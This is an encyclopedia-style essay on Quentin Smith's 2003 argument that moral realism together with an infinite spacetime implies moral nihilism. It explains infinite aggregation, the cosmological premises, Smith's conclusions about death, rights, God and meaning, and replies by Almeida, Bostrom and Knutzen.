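# Quentin Smith's argument that moral realism and infinite spacetime imply moral nihilism

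## Adding up value in an infinite universe

Infinite ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that asks how to judge better and worse in a universe with infinitely many good or bad things. If there is already an infinite amount of good, a little more seems to add nothing. The American philosopher Quentin Smith used this idea in *Moral Realism and Infinite Spacetime Imply Moral Nihilism* to argue that nothing anyone does makes a moral difference. The chapter appeared in Heather Dyke's collection *Time and Ethics* (2003), which grew out of a 2001 conference at the University of Otago in New Zealand.

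Smith (1952–2020) wrote about time, religion and Big Bang cosmology. Joldersma & Klein's obituary, *Quentin P. Smith*, mentions his 23 years at Western Michigan University and a 1996 award for work on the philosophy of time and quantum cosmology. Cosmology matters to his argument, which rests on a claim about the size and future of the universe as much as on any claim about ethics.

### Realism, nihilism and aggregation

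Moral realism is the view that some things are good or bad, right or wrong, whatever anyone believes about them. The Secular Frontier's *Quentin Smith's Argument for Moral Realism* (2014) reports that Smith distinguished first-level ethical beliefs, such as the belief that philosophical understanding is at least as valuable as aesthetic enjoyment, from second-level beliefs, which are about first-level ones. Moral realism is a second-level belief because it concerns ethical beliefs in general, and it does not settle which things are good.

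Philosophers ordinarily use "moral nihilism" to mean the denial that there are any moral facts, which is incompatible with moral realism. One form of it is moral error theory, whose defenders, as Townend explains in a thesis on the subject, hold that every claim that something has a property like goodness is false. Smith's title is consistent because he uses the word differently. A nihilist in his sense can grant that pain is bad and kindness good, and still hold that it makes no moral difference whether anyone acts kindly.

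Smith gets from realism to nihilism through aggregation, the idea that the value of a whole world depends on the values of its parts. Philosophers call the parts that bear value "locations". A location might be a person, a moment of someone's life or a cubic metre of space. One could aggregate by, for example, taking the average over the locations or looking at the worst-off one, but Smith adds up their values. Classical utilitarians also add, summing pleasure, subtracting pain and recommending the act that leaves the largest balance.

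Adding up value causes no trouble in a finite universe, however big. Suppose the universe holds 10²² units of value and someone does a kindness worth five. Those five units are a tiny share of the whole, but they still raise the total, which is what matters in a theory that adds up value. Bostrom (2011) makes the same point about the Holocaust in *Infinite Ethics*. If a hundred thousand other planets had had holocausts of their own, the one on Earth might be a tiny fraction of all suffering, but it would still have destroyed millions of lives.

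### Counting with aleph-zero

In an infinite universe, a local gain in value may not increase the total, because of how infinite numbers add.

Mathematicians treat two infinite collections as the same size if their members can be paired one to one with none left over. Aleph-zero (ℵ₀) is the size of the collection of natural numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on), and it is the smallest infinite size.

Imagine a row of boxes with the labels 1, 2, 3, … and one unit of value in each. Now add five boxes. Raise every old label by five, so that box 1 becomes box 6 and box 2 becomes box 7, and give the newcomers the labels 1 to 5. Every box has a label and every label has a box, exactly as before. The collection has not grown:

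ℵ₀ + 5 = ℵ₀

Running the same relabelling backwards shows that taking five boxes away makes no difference either. Even adding a second infinite row makes none. Double the old labels, so that they occupy 2, 4, 6, …, and give the new boxes the odd numbers. Hence:

ℵ₀ + ℵ₀ = ℵ₀

Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer. Removing the even numbers from the natural numbers leaves the odd ones, which suggests that ℵ₀ − ℵ₀ is ℵ₀. Removing all the natural numbers leaves nothing, which suggests 0, and removing only those above 5 leaves five numbers, which suggests 5. Almeida (2010), in *Two Challenges to Moral Nihilism*, a reply to Smith, writes ℵ₀ − ℵ₀ = ℵ₀ in the main text and takes it back in a note. The lack of a single answer limits what the arithmetic can prove. No finite gain or loss changes an infinite total, but an infinite loss may leave it unchanged or wipe it out.

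Infinitely many locations with some positive value do not guarantee an infinite total. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, give the example of a world where people's levels of happiness are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on for ever, which add up to exactly 1. Such a world is better than one where a single person has 0.9 and everyone else has nothing, and a small kindness in it would still raise the total. The total must be infinite if nothing is bad and infinitely many locations each have at least some fixed positive amount of value, which in Smith's argument is one unit. It can also be infinite without such a minimum, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows beyond any limit.

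### An infinite total and no total at all

Even with a floor in place, writers on infinite value often run together two quite different situations.

Suppose that every location has at least one unit of positive value and nothing anywhere is bad. Then the world's total value is well defined and infinite, and it stays the same whatever anyone does, because each act adds or removes only a finite amount.

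Now suppose that infinitely many locations have a value of +1 and infinitely many others a value of −1. Here the sum depends on how one does the summing. Lauwers and Vallentyne show this just by moving the brackets:

(1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … = 0

1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … = 1

If one may also change the order, things get worse. Bostrom takes two goods for every bad, which gives

(1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1) + …

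A mixed world has infinitely many locations worth +1 and infinitely many worth −1. If we add them in groups of two goods and one bad, each group is worth 1 and the sum grows to infinity. If we use two bads for every good, the sum falls to minus infinity. Both methods count every location, because neither the goods nor the bads run out and each one is eventually reached. When the locations are hours, one might insist on adding them in order of time, but if the hours alternate between +1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles. When the locations are people, there is no natural order to follow. A mixed world of this kind therefore has no net value, which is different from having a net value of zero or infinity.

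Vallentyne and Rubio (2019), in *Infinity in ethics*, distinguish infinite totals from undefined ones. The distinction matters for Smith's argument because he calls an act morally indifferent if the total value of the universe is the same with or without it. In the all-positive world, every finite act meets this definition. In the mixed world, there is no total to compare, so the definition gives no verdict, whereas Smith's argument needs the totals to be equal. Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, accordingly describes outcomes with undefined sums as incomparable.

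One can count the goods and the bads separately. Each total is infinite, and no finite act changes either. Bostrom thus arrives at what he calls infinitarian paralysis, the apparent result that in an infinite world every possible act is ethically indifferent. This is a serious problem for utilitarians however one describes it. But if the goods and bads have no defined balance, the fact that neither total changes does not show that the balance stays the same. If suffering has negative value and the universe contains infinitely much of it, the world is mixed, whereas Smith's argument, at least as Almeida reconstructs it, concerns a world where every region of space has positive value.

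### Is the universe infinite?

Smith based his claim that the universe is infinite on astronomy. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that distant supernovae, or exploding stars, were fainter than expected, a sign that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. In the passages that Almeida quotes, Smith reads these observations as showing that the universe will never contract, and so that aleph-zero hours lie ahead. Smith also had a theory that the past is infinite, but he left it aside and assumed a beginning about 15 billion years ago. He took astronomers to have shown that space is hyperbolic too, which implies that at every moment it contains aleph-zero separate cubes of equal size.

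In the standard Big Bang model, space can be closed, hyperbolic (or "open"), or flat. Closed space curves round on itself like the surface of a ball. Its volume is finite, and a traveller who kept going straight ahead would eventually arrive home. The angles of a very large triangle would add up to more than 180 degrees in closed space, less than 180 in hyperbolic space, and exactly 180 in flat space, as in school geometry.

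Flat space, like hyperbolic space, can be infinite. Knutzen explains in *Every History* that a space goes on forever if it has no edge and does not curve back on itself. Bostrom adds the condition that space must have the simplest topology. A flat space can also join up with itself, like the screen of an old video game where a character walks off to the right and comes back on the left, and then it is finite.

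Smith's astronomy is dated on this point, but that doesn't weaken his argument much. Measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, now favour flat space over hyperbolic. The final analysis from the Planck satellite, combined with galaxy surveys, put the contribution of curvature at zero to within about two parts in a thousand. Wilkinson describes the flat model as widely accepted and takes it to imply an infinite volume, which goes slightly further than the measurements can. Their margin of error includes a very slight positive curvature, which would make space enormous but finite. The EA Forum wiki (2022) states more cautiously that an infinite universe fits all the data but is very hard to distinguish from a very big one, and that no probability for either has won general acceptance.

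An endless future has, if anything, become less certain since Smith wrote. The universe will expand forever if dark energy, the name for whatever is accelerating its expansion, keeps a constant density. In March 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps the positions of millions of galaxies, reported that its data fit better with dark energy that changes over time. The preference was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova data the team added, and physicists usually require five to claim a discovery. If dark energy does change, the universe need not collapse, but nobody could infer an infinite future from the present rate of expansion without a theory of how dark energy will behave.

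Smith's argument would probably work with only one of his two infinities. If every region of space has value at every moment, then a closed universe that lasts forever contains aleph-zero units of value, and so does an infinite space that lasts for an hour. The EA Forum's wiki points out that an infinite universe would pose no problem for theories that give value only to conscious beings if only finitely many regions were inhabited. It adds that matter appears to be uniform on large scales, which makes it hard to believe that life would stop at some distance from Earth. As for time, *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* suggests that chance fluctuations or new rounds of cosmic inflation will eventually produce infinitely many future galaxies. Smith's argument does not depend on any of this, since he counts empty space among the things that have value.

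Another question is whether human acts have only finite effects. Wilkinson notes that, on the inflationary view, the universe may have infinite volume even though no one can influence more than a finite part of it. This would help Smith, because only an infinite loss could lower an aleph-zero total, and nobody could cause one.

### Infinite value before 2003

The puzzle predates Smith's work. Lauwers and Vallentyne trace it to Frank Ramsey, who encountered it in the 1920s as the problem of adding up welfare over an endless future, and economists studying growth returned to it in the 1960s. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001), economists discovered it first and philosophers then discovered it twice.

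The two philosophers were Krister Segerberg, who published a proposed solution in 1976, and Mark Nelson. Nelson's *Utilitarian Eschatology* (1991) argues that utilitarianism, once applied, implies that all pleasure and pain must one day end or else dwindle away infinitely. If they went on for ever without dwindling, every act would lead to the same infinite sum, and the theory would give no reason to prefer one act to another. Nelson thought this should make utilitarianism unattractive to anyone who denies that claims about value can imply facts about the future. There was some confusion at the time about who had raised the subject first. *Landesman Reviews Vallentyne* (1995) credits Nelson and argues against a rival claim on behalf of Anthony Quinton, but doesn't mention Segerberg.

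Peter Vallentyne answered Nelson in 1993 with a rule for comparing endless futures. In 1997 he and Shelly Kagan generalised it, arguing that one infinite world can be better than another even when both have the same infinite total value. Tim Mulgan's *Transcending the infinite utility debate* (2002) instead advises utilitarians to bypass the debate.

Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* was published in 2011, but its first preprint dates from 2003, the year of Smith's chapter. The idea was already circulating before then. In *Infinite utility*, a post to an internet mailing list, Bostrom (1998) raised a related worry about Pascal's wager, and a reply quotes the observation that in an open universe the totals of pleasure and pain are both infinite "no matter what you do". Most of these writers treated the result as a fault in a moral theory that its defenders should repair and its critics could exploit,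 whereas Smith argued for accepting it.

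## Smith's argument and what it is meant to show

Smith assumes that everything has value, that value adds up and that the universe is infinite. He takes the first two to be necessary truths, which would hold however the universe had turned out, and the third to be a contingent fact that astronomers have discovered. Almeida reconstructs the argument from these assumptions in five steps.

### Everything has value

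Smith calls his first assumption global moral realism. It holds that all organisms have value, as do lifeless matter and energy, space, time and the states of all these things, whether or not any conscious being believes they do. The view combines the familiar claim that value does not depend on opinion with a very unusual claim about which things have value. A utilitarian who thinks the badness of pain is an objective fact accepts the first claim but has no reason to accept the second.

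Almeida finds it hard to see what could give a vacuum value, and most philosophers would probably agree. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, quotes the moral philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that a universe without minds would contain nothing good in itself. But Kahane also describes how someone might arrive at a view like Smith's. G. E. Moore once held that natural beauty has a little value even if nobody enjoys it. If the Grand Canyon has such value, then presumably so do the canyons of Mars and of countless unnamed planets. It is then hard to deny it to supernovas, black holes or the darkness between the galaxies. Kahane treats this as a reason not to grant value to unenjoyed beauty in the first place, since all that beauty could outweigh the value of anything on Earth, while Smith accepts these consequences.

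His second assumption is that value adds up. Averaging it instead would do little to avoid his conclusion. A kindness worth five units raises the average over a region of N cubes by 5/N, which shrinks towards zero as the region grows to include the whole universe. Judging the universe by its minimum value would not help either if infinitely many cubes of empty space all have the lowest possible value, because improving one of them leaves the others unchanged.

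### From an infinite total to moral nihilism

With the infinity of space and time added, the steps in Almeida's reconstruction are roughly these:

1. The universe contains an infinite amount of value.
2. An action is morally indifferent if the total value of the universe is the same whether or not anyone performs it.
3. Every empirically possible action is morally indifferent.
4. Moral nihilism is true if and only if every empirically possible action is morally indifferent.
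5. Therefore, moral nihilism is true.

Steps 2 and 4 are definitions, so the substantive claims are steps 1 and 3. Step 3 does not quite follow from the earlier steps, because an infinite total could still change if somebody destroyed enough value. The phrase "empirically possible" presumably rules out acts on that scale, such as abolishing space. People can only affect finite amounts of value, and adding or subtracting a finite amount leaves a total of aleph-zero unchanged.

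Smith could defend step 3 even more strongly. Suppose someone could damage infinitely many places at once. If global moral realism is a necessary truth and guarantees at least one unit of value to every cube of space, the damaged places would still have at least one unit each, and the total would still be infinite. On these assumptions, nobody could lower the total without making the universe finite.

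This guarantee has the odd consequence that even a cube of space in which someone is being tortured must have at least one unit of value, so torture can reduce a place's value but never make it negative. Anyone who thinks suffering has negative value and can outweigh whatever else is there will reject the guarantee. They may then have to deal with a mixed world, for which step 2 gives no answer.

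A different worry about step 2 is that morality may involve more than producing value. Breaking a promise, for example, might be wrong even if it does no harm. Almeida acknowledges that the definition seems biased towards value, but says that Smith's total also includes every instance of justice in a person's life, a society or an institution. Suppose a court acquits an innocent defendant and the justice of this is worth a thousand units. Those units are added to the value of any pleasure or relief the acquittal brings, and neither changes an infinite total.

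Including justice in the total value should satisfy people who see it as one of the things worth promoting, but not those who think a court must not convict an innocent person even to prevent two wrongful convictions elsewhere. They think justice limits what anyone may do for the sake of the total, so treating it as part of the total misrepresents it. They can accept everything Smith says about the size of the universe and still deny that a harmless betrayal is morally indifferent.

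Smith's nihilism presupposes facts about value and, as Knutzen notes, is contingent. If space were closed and time came to an end, the total value would be finite and saving a life would increase it. Astronomical evidence could therefore refute Smith's nihilism, but not the usual kind. Kahane points out that if a scientific picture of the world rules out objective value, it would do so however small the universe was.

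### Why there must be a minimum

Step 1 does not follow just from the claim that everything has value. If the value of successive cubes of space shrank fast enough, like the happiness levels of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total would be finite and a small act of kindness would raise it.

A reader makes this objection in *Moral Nihilism and the Existence of God*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, but misidentifies Smith's mistake as assuming that the possible amounts of value can be matched with the whole numbers. The fractions above can also be matched with the whole numbers, yet their sum is finite. Smith's argument needs a minimum amount of value, which could be as small as a billionth of a unit.

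Smith could defend the claim that total value is infinite by stipulating that value comes in whole units, but there is a better defence. Matter seems to be spread evenly on large scales, so at any one moment large cubes of space of equal size should contain about the same things. If their value depends on what they contain, they should also have about the same value. For the sum over infinite space to be finite, all but a few cubes would need to have almost no value, and it would be strange for a realist to think that value fades with distance from some favoured spot.

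A minimum over time is harder to defend. As the universe expands, a cube of a given size will on average contain less and less matter. If the value of each cube halved every billion years, even an endless future would add only a finite amount of value to each cube. Smith values empty space for its own sake, which helps him here because a vacuum does not get any emptier. He could also rely on infinite space, which is enough for his argument without an endless future.

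### How much depends on valuing everything?

Global moral realism is the easiest of Smith's assumptions to reject, but rejecting it may not be enough to avoid conclusions like his. Almeida calls it much stronger than Smith needs and says that weaker utilitarian assumptions lead to similar results. Bostrom's argument needs only an infinite number of happy and sad people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), which discusses Smith in its section on nihilism, mentions an intermediate version in which stars have value but the space around them need not. If there are infinitely many stars and each is worth at least some fixed positive amount, their total value is infinite.

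These versions do not give equally clear results. People suffer, so a universe with infinitely many lives may be a mixed world with no defined total. Smith's own premise makes the total definite by guaranteeing a unit of value for every cube of space. That premise is implausible, but a more plausible one gives a result that is harder to state.

A critic might instead grant that rocks have value but say that no amount of it could equal even the smallest amount of the value of conscious life. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B. Kahane suggests it as one way to stop the value of canyons from outweighing that of people. How well it works against Smith depends on how common life is. If only Earth has life, the higher kind of value is finite and acts of kindness add to it. But if there are infinitely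 many inhabited planets, the higher kind of value may be infinite too, and Smith can make the same argument using only the value of conscious life.

Moral realism may not be essential either, despite its place in the title. Kahane argues that even if value comes from human attitudes, people can still ask how important something is in the universe as a whole. Someone who holds such a view and cares about happiness wherever it occurs would face the same infinite sum. Realism matters to Smith mostly because his version gives value to places that nobody has ever thought about.

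### Comparing a life with a death

Smith also applies the arithmetic to himself, writing that his whole life is less valuable than his state of being dead. By "being dead" he means the continued existence of the matter and energy that made up his body when he died, even after the atoms have drifted far apart. A life can contain only a finite number of units of value. If the dead person's particles together have the minimum value of one unit at each time, they will have aleph-zero units over an endless future. Smith concludes that being dead is infinitely more valuable than being alive, and that the same is true of every living thing.

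Suppose someone lives for 80 years and each year is worth a million units. The life is then worth

80 × 1,000,000 = 80,000,000 units.

If being dead is worth one unit a year, its total value equals that of the life after 80 million years and exceeds it from then on. If the life were a million times better, this would take 80 trillion years. No finite value for a year of life would change the outcome, so Smith does not have to say how much better it is to be a person than a cloud of atoms.

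With these figures, Smith doesn't need an infinite future. By his dating, the universe was about 15 billion years old when he wrote. At one unit a year, the matter that would become the person was worth about 15 billion units before the birth, nearly 190 times as much as the life. A sufficiently valuable life could be worth more than that, but an infinite future would outweigh any life.

The comparison doesn't show that anyone would be better off dead, because the value after death belongs to a set of particles and nobody is left for whom it could be good. It also gives no reason to die sooner. In the example, another year alive contains a million units of value instead of one, but the total over all time is aleph-zero either way. By Smith's definition, it is therefore morally indifferent whether the person lives for the extra year.

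The passage also relies more heavily than the rest of the argument on a minimum value over time. It follows a fixed collection of particles, so infinite space cannot make their total value infinite. If their value fell fast enough as they scattered, their total value after death would be finite and might never match that of a good life. Smith would have to maintain that an atom has the same value wherever it ends up.

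### Rights, dignity and God

According to Almeida, Smith further concludes from moral nihilism that nobody has a right to life, that persons have no intrinsic dignity, and that God does not exist.

Smith's reasoning about the right to life is probably that such a right would make killing wrong, but a killing leaves the total value of the universe unchanged and is therefore morally indifferent. This may seem to conflict with his view that the protection of rights counts toward that total. He could reply that justice is a valuable feature of a society whose courts protect people, but that nobody is ever morally required to preserve it. Rights would then exist legally and socially but have no moral force.

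Dignity is a harder case, since global moral realism says that every person has value whatever anyone thinks. Smith must mean that this value gives nobody a moral reason to treat a person one way rather than another. A Kantian would reply that dignity cannot be added up. Kant held that anything with a price can be replaced by something equivalent, while anything with dignity has no equivalent. On this view, Smith's calculation leaves dignity out, so its result cannot show that people lack dignity.

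The conclusion about God needs a premise that the short summaries leave out. The blog Naturalistic atheism gives the argument in four lines: moral realism is true, the universe is infinite, at least one relevant version of aggregative value theory is true, and therefore God does not exist. None of the first three lines mentions God. Internet Infidels' *Quentin Smith*, a guide to his writings, classes the chapter as a logical argument from moral nihilism to atheism, which suggests a reconstruction like this one:

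1. If God exists, then it makes a moral difference what people do.
2. It makes no moral difference what people do.
3. Therefore, God does not exist.

Most theists would accept the first line, since they believe in a perfectly good God who cares whether people act well. The second is Smith's nihilism. The argument is valid, but a theist can run it in reverse, starting from God's existence and concluding that one of Smith's assumptions about value or the universe must be false.

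One could also argue from God's own conduct that no perfectly good being can exist. Such a being chooses better acts over worse ones, which is impossible if no act is better than any other. This version is weaker because Smith's nihilism covers only empirically possible actions. An omnipotent God could presumably have made a finite universe, or none at all, and that choice would have changed the total value.

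If Smith is right that his claims about value are necessary truths, theists who believe that God exists necessarily could not escape his argument by showing that the universe is finite. The mere possibility of an infinite universe of the kind Smith describes would refute their belief, because God would not exist in it, and a being that might not have existed does not exist necessarily. They would have to say that such a universe is impossible.

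### Meaning as an illusion

Smith also concludes that life is meaningless. This conclusion goes beyond the claim that all acts are morally indifferent, and it needs a premise about what meaning is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument, a life can matter only if it adds objective value to the world. Since the world already has an infinite amount of value, no life can do so.

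Smith had been writing about such questions for more than a decade. In 1990 the philosophers Jonathan Westphal and Christopher Cherry criticised Thomas Nagel's view that life is absurd because people take their lives seriously but can also step back to a viewpoint from which that seriousness seems unjustified. Smith (1991) responded to their criticism in *Concerning the Absurdity of Life*. According to Westphal and Cherry's reply, *On Value and value* (1991), Smith accused them of contradicting themselves by saying both that Mozart's Piano Concerto No. 23 is not insignificant compared with cosmic radiation and that a person of integrity or humanity could live without making any formal claim to value. They replied that they had put the concerto's "emotional value" in scare quotes because they disapproved of the phrase. On Smith's later argument, any performance of the concerto has finite value,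 so radiation has infinitely more if it fills an infinite universe and has even a small minimum value in each region.

By 1997 Smith had set out a more hopeful position in *Ethical and Religious Thought in Analytic Philosophy of Language*, where, according to Almeida, he argues for global moral realism. Secular Frontier's *Quentin Smith on Bertrand Russell on “Unyielding Despair” and the Meaning of Life* quotes the book's definitions, on which human life has an objective ethical meaning if moral realism is true and an objective religious meaning if theism is true. An atheist who is also a moral realist can therefore think that life has an objective ethical meaning but no objective religious meaning. Smith found this combination in Russell's essay *A Free Man's Worship*. He added that the lack of religious meaning need cause despair only in people who want life to have such a meaning.

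By those definitions, the first premise of the 2003 argument would make life ethically meaningful, because it is a form of moral realism. Yet Smith ends the chapter by calling life meaningless. He had either changed his mind or come to use the word differently. In 1997 the existence of objective values was enough for life to be meaningful, but by 2003 he also required that people could affect how much value there is.

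Near the end of the chapter, Smith explains why hardly anybody notices that life is meaningless. To survive and reproduce, creatures must generally feel that their actions are worthwhile and that people have rights. Evolution has therefore given people an illusion of meaning, and genes keep people's rare moments of insight from disrupting daily life. Smith himself has the illusion that his efforts are not "utterly futile" while he is working on the paper, but when he stops to reflect he realises that more work on it would waste energy.

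This doesn't refute the argument, since a pointless chapter can have a true conclusion. It also doesn't give Smith a moral reason to stop writing. On his view, abandoning the chapter would be as morally indifferent as finishing it, and the wasted energy would not make the universe worse.

Smith's appeal to evolution causes more trouble for his earlier work. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar argument by Michael Ruse and E. O. Wilson, who hold that people believe in objective morality because the belief helped their ancestors, whether or not it was true. Smith uses evolution to explain away the feeling that actions matter, but he keeps the belief that things have objective value. If natural selection can make futile actions seem worthwhile, it could presumably also make worthless things seem valuable. In the 1997 book, Smith had defended moral realism with what he called the argument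 from veridical seeming, which, as the name suggests, treats the way things seem as evidence of how they are. Secular Frontier's *Are Atheism and Moral Realism Logically Incompatible?* lists a post that sketches an evolutionary objection to that argument.

Smith could answer that his argument about infinite value gives him an independent reason to distrust the feeling that actions matter. But that argument assumes global moral realism. If he accepts realism because things seem to have value, he is trusting one appearance to dismiss another. Most people would find it at least as obvious that it matters whether they help a drowning child as that a cubic metre of empty space has value.

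## Replies that reject a premise or settle for local reasons

One can object to Smith by insisting that it matters whether a child drowns. Almeida, who wrote the fullest direct reply, instead tries to show that the argument fails even if value adds up, as Smith assumes. He attacks step 3, the claim that every empirically possible action is morally indifferent.

### Leaving hell one by one

Almeida's first challenge is a story about infinitely many people who start out in hell. Each has a number, and person n spends n seconds there before choosing to go to heaven for ever. If a second in hell is worth −1 and a second in heaven is worth +1, the first few lives look like this:

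| | Second 1 | Second 2 | Second 3 | Second 4 | Second 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Person 2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Person 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Person 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Each row represents a life and has a finite number of minuses followed by endless pluses, so every life is good overall. Each column represents a moment. The first is all minuses, and every later column has a finite number of pluses followed by endless minuses. During second 1,000, for example, 999 people are in heaven and everyone else is in hell. The world is infinitely good if one adds up its value person by person, but infinitely bad if one adds it up moment by moment.

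Almeida adds up value by person, because he stipulates that lives are the only things of value in the world he describes. He concludes that people who each contribute a finite amount of good can vastly improve a world that always has infinitely many people in hell, and he takes this to contradict Smith.

The puzzle remains even if heaven doesn't last forever. Suppose person n spends 2n seconds in heaven and then ceases to exist. That life is worth n, and the lives together are worth 1 + 2 + 3 + …, which is infinite. Yet at every moment infinitely many people are still in hell.

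Suppose that, in this version, person 5 spends one more second in hell and one fewer in heaven, so that the life is worth 3 instead of 5. The total over all lives is still infinite, and the total over all moments is still infinitely negative. If the locations are the separate seconds of each life, this is a mixed world with no total, and Smith's definition of moral indifference doesn't settle the case. A single finite act doesn't raise the total on any of these ways of counting. The story shows that the total depends on how one adds, which is a problem for anyone who adds up value, but it doesn't refute step 3.

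The choices do matter collectively, since no life would have been good if everyone had refused to leave hell. Smith can accept this because he says only that no single action makes a difference. In the original story, a single refusal could also matter, because it would turn an infinitely good life into an infinitely bad one, but nobody on Earth has a choice with such consequences.

Almeida tells a similar story about space, in which cube n is bad for n seconds and good from then on. Smith would say this is impossible, because under global moral realism every cube has positive value at every time. Almeida admits in a note that his world may be metaphysically impossible on Smith's view, and claims only that it is epistemically possible, meaning that for all anyone knows it could be real. That is a fair reply for people who doubt that every cube always has positive value, but that doubt already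 gives them a reason to reject Smith's argument.

### The bulldozer

The second, more ambitious challenge aims to derive a contradiction. Almeida borrows the set-up from John Hawthorne, who was developing an idea of José Benardete's. A wall one foot thick stands two miles along a road. A second wall, half a foot thick, stands at one and a half miles. A third, a quarter of a foot thick, stands at one and a quarter miles, and so on. The walls get closer together towards the one-mile mark, so infinitely many fit on the road. Each wall has one unit of value, and nothing else in this world has any.

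Someone now drives a bulldozer from the far end. At one mile an hour, it reaches the second wall after 30 minutes, the third after 45 and the fourth after 52½. After about an hour it has knocked down every wall.

Let W₀ be the world with all the walls standing, W₁ the world without the first wall, W₂ the world without the first two, and so on. If the loss of each wall is morally indifferent, then

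W₀ = W₁, W₁ = W₂, W₂ = W₃, …

where the equals sign means "is equally as good as". This relation is transitive: if one world is equally as good as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is equally as good as the third. Almeida concludes that W₀ is equally as good as the world with no walls. But W₀ has infinite value and the empty road has none. Since he finds transitivity too obvious to give up, he rejects step 3.

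The last inference is a mistake, because Almeida writes the series as if it had a final step. Transitivity can join any finite number of these equalities, so W₀ is exactly as good as W₁,₀₀₀ or W₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. Smith would agree, because infinitely many walls are still standing in each. But the empty road isn't Wₙ for any number n. There is no last wall, so no step goes from one wall to none, and the chain of equalities never reaches the empty road.

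Ordinary arithmetic has similar cases. If we subtract a half from 1, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, the remainder is positive after every subtraction but 0 once all of them are done. If the road had finitely many walls, the chain would reach the empty road, but losing a single wall would lower the total, so the first equality would be false.

Almeida's contradiction depends on the further principle that if all the worlds in an endless series are equally good, the world they lead up to is equally good too. Smith has no reason to accept this principle. His argument relies on the fact that subtracting a finite number from ℵ₀ leaves ℵ₀, but subtracting an infinite number may leave nothing, as Almeida concedes. The challenge does refute the view that ℵ₀ − ℵ₀ is always ℵ₀.

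One could instead treat the whole drive as a single action. It takes the total from infinity to zero, so it is not morally indifferent, and if anyone could do it, step 3 would be false. But step 3 covers only empirically possible actions, and nobody could build this road, let alone clear it, because the walls are thinner than an atom by the thirty-fifth one.

The example does show an awkward consequence of Smith's position. If everyone in an infinite population destroyed one valuable thing, the universe could lose all its value even though no one's action made a moral difference. That might be a reason to reject Smith's definition of moral indifference, but it isn't a contradiction.

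### Causing or preventing a holocaust

Bostrom thinks the conclusion that nothing anyone does matters is absurd enough to refute any theory that leads to it, even if it involves no contradiction. If the right act is the one that produces the greatest total value, then in an infinite world it makes no ethical difference whether people cause another holocaust or prevent one. He writes, "If any non-contradictory normative implication is a reductio ad absurdum, this one is."

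Bostrom later says that this should count as a reductio by everyone's standards, and adds in an endnote that Smith "seems to accept this conclusion". That is all he says about Smith, so his paper is not a reply in the way Almeida's is. Bostrom and Smith largely agree about the implications, but Smith accepts the result, while Bostrom is sure it is false and concludes that the theory must be changed or abandoned.

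Philosophers disagree about how much a strange case should count against a moral theory. Some reject a theory if it implies a shocking verdict about any case they can coherently describe, even a physically impossible one. Others care only about cases that people might actually face. A two-mile road with infinitely many walls on it would worry only the first group. But Bostrom points out that the holocaust verdict concerns the world people probably live in, so any theory with that implication fails even the most lenient test.

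The problem can arise even in a finite universe, if people don't know its size. People who try to maximise expected value weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability. If they give an infinite universe a one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected amounts of good and bad are both infinite whatever they do. The rule then gives them no guidance, even if the universe is in fact finite and Smith's nihilism is therefore false.

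### Counting only what an act changes

Bostrom considers a rule that people should look only at the effects of their acts and ignore the value of everything else. He imagines an endless line of people who are alternately happy (+1) and unhappy (−1), in which someone can raise one happy person from +1 to +2. Total well-being is undefined both before and after the act, but the act adds 1 to one person's well-being, so the rule recommends it.

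The drawback is that people can have a duty to do good even when they know it won't change the total value of the world. Bostrom considers this a problem for consequentialists, who usually say that good acts are right because they make the world better. It seems minor compared with indifference about a holocaust, and it isn't a problem for people who don't think morality is all about improving the world.

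The rule also exposes a weakness in Smith's definition of moral indifference. In a finite universe, an act changes the total by the sum of the changes it makes, so everyday examples can't show whether people care about the total or about the changes. The two differ only in an infinite universe, where a kindness still makes someone better off but the total stays the same. Smith can define "morally indifferent" in terms of the total, but he then needs a separate argument that acts which are indifferent in this sense don't matter.

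Bostrom nevertheless thinks the causal rule fails because of uncertainty about physics. According to relativity, nobody can affect anything outside their future light cone, the region that light from them could reach. Cosmology suggests that this region contains only finitely many lives. But a reasonable person should allow a small chance that current physics is wrong and that an act could affect infinitely many lives. The value of such an effect may be undefined. If it is, even a one-in-a-million chance of the effect makes the act's expected value undefined, and nobody can use the rule to decide what to do.

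One could decide to ignore everything outside the light cone. Bostrom replies that if faster-than-light influence were possible, the people it harmed or benefited would surely matter. People might also affect infinitely many lives without exceeding the speed of light, for instance in an infinite universe with endless cycles. Knutzen mentions an argument by Eric Schwitzgebel and Jacob Barandes that, in an infinite universe, almost everything anyone does eventually causes almost everything.

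These are serious problems for a rule that people are supposed to follow, but they do less to defend Smith. His definition is about whether an act in fact changes the total, whatever the agent expects. A critic can likewise ask what an act in fact changes, and that question has an answer if the effects are finite.

Another way to favour nearby value would be to give value less weight the further away it is. Bostrom rejects this, citing Derek Parfit's remark that nobody thinks people's concern for the effects of their acts should fall by some percentage per yard. Such discounting also might not produce a finite sum. If the weight halves with each step outwards while the value doubles, every step contributes the same amount.

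### If every history happens somewhere

Knutzen defends local reasons more fully in an article that also contains a short reply to Smith. The article appeared online in September 2024, and his Central European University profile page lists it in the July 2026 issue of *The Philosophical Quarterly*.

Knutzen's reply to Smith follows G. E. Moore's answer to sceptics. Moore said he was more certain that he had hands than that any argument against the external world's existence was sound. Knutzen likewise thinks it much more likely that an argument for nihilism contains a mistake than that people's reasons to pursue happiness or help those in need are illusory. He calls Smith's assumptions "strong and implausible", and adds that a more modest argument would face the same difficulty.

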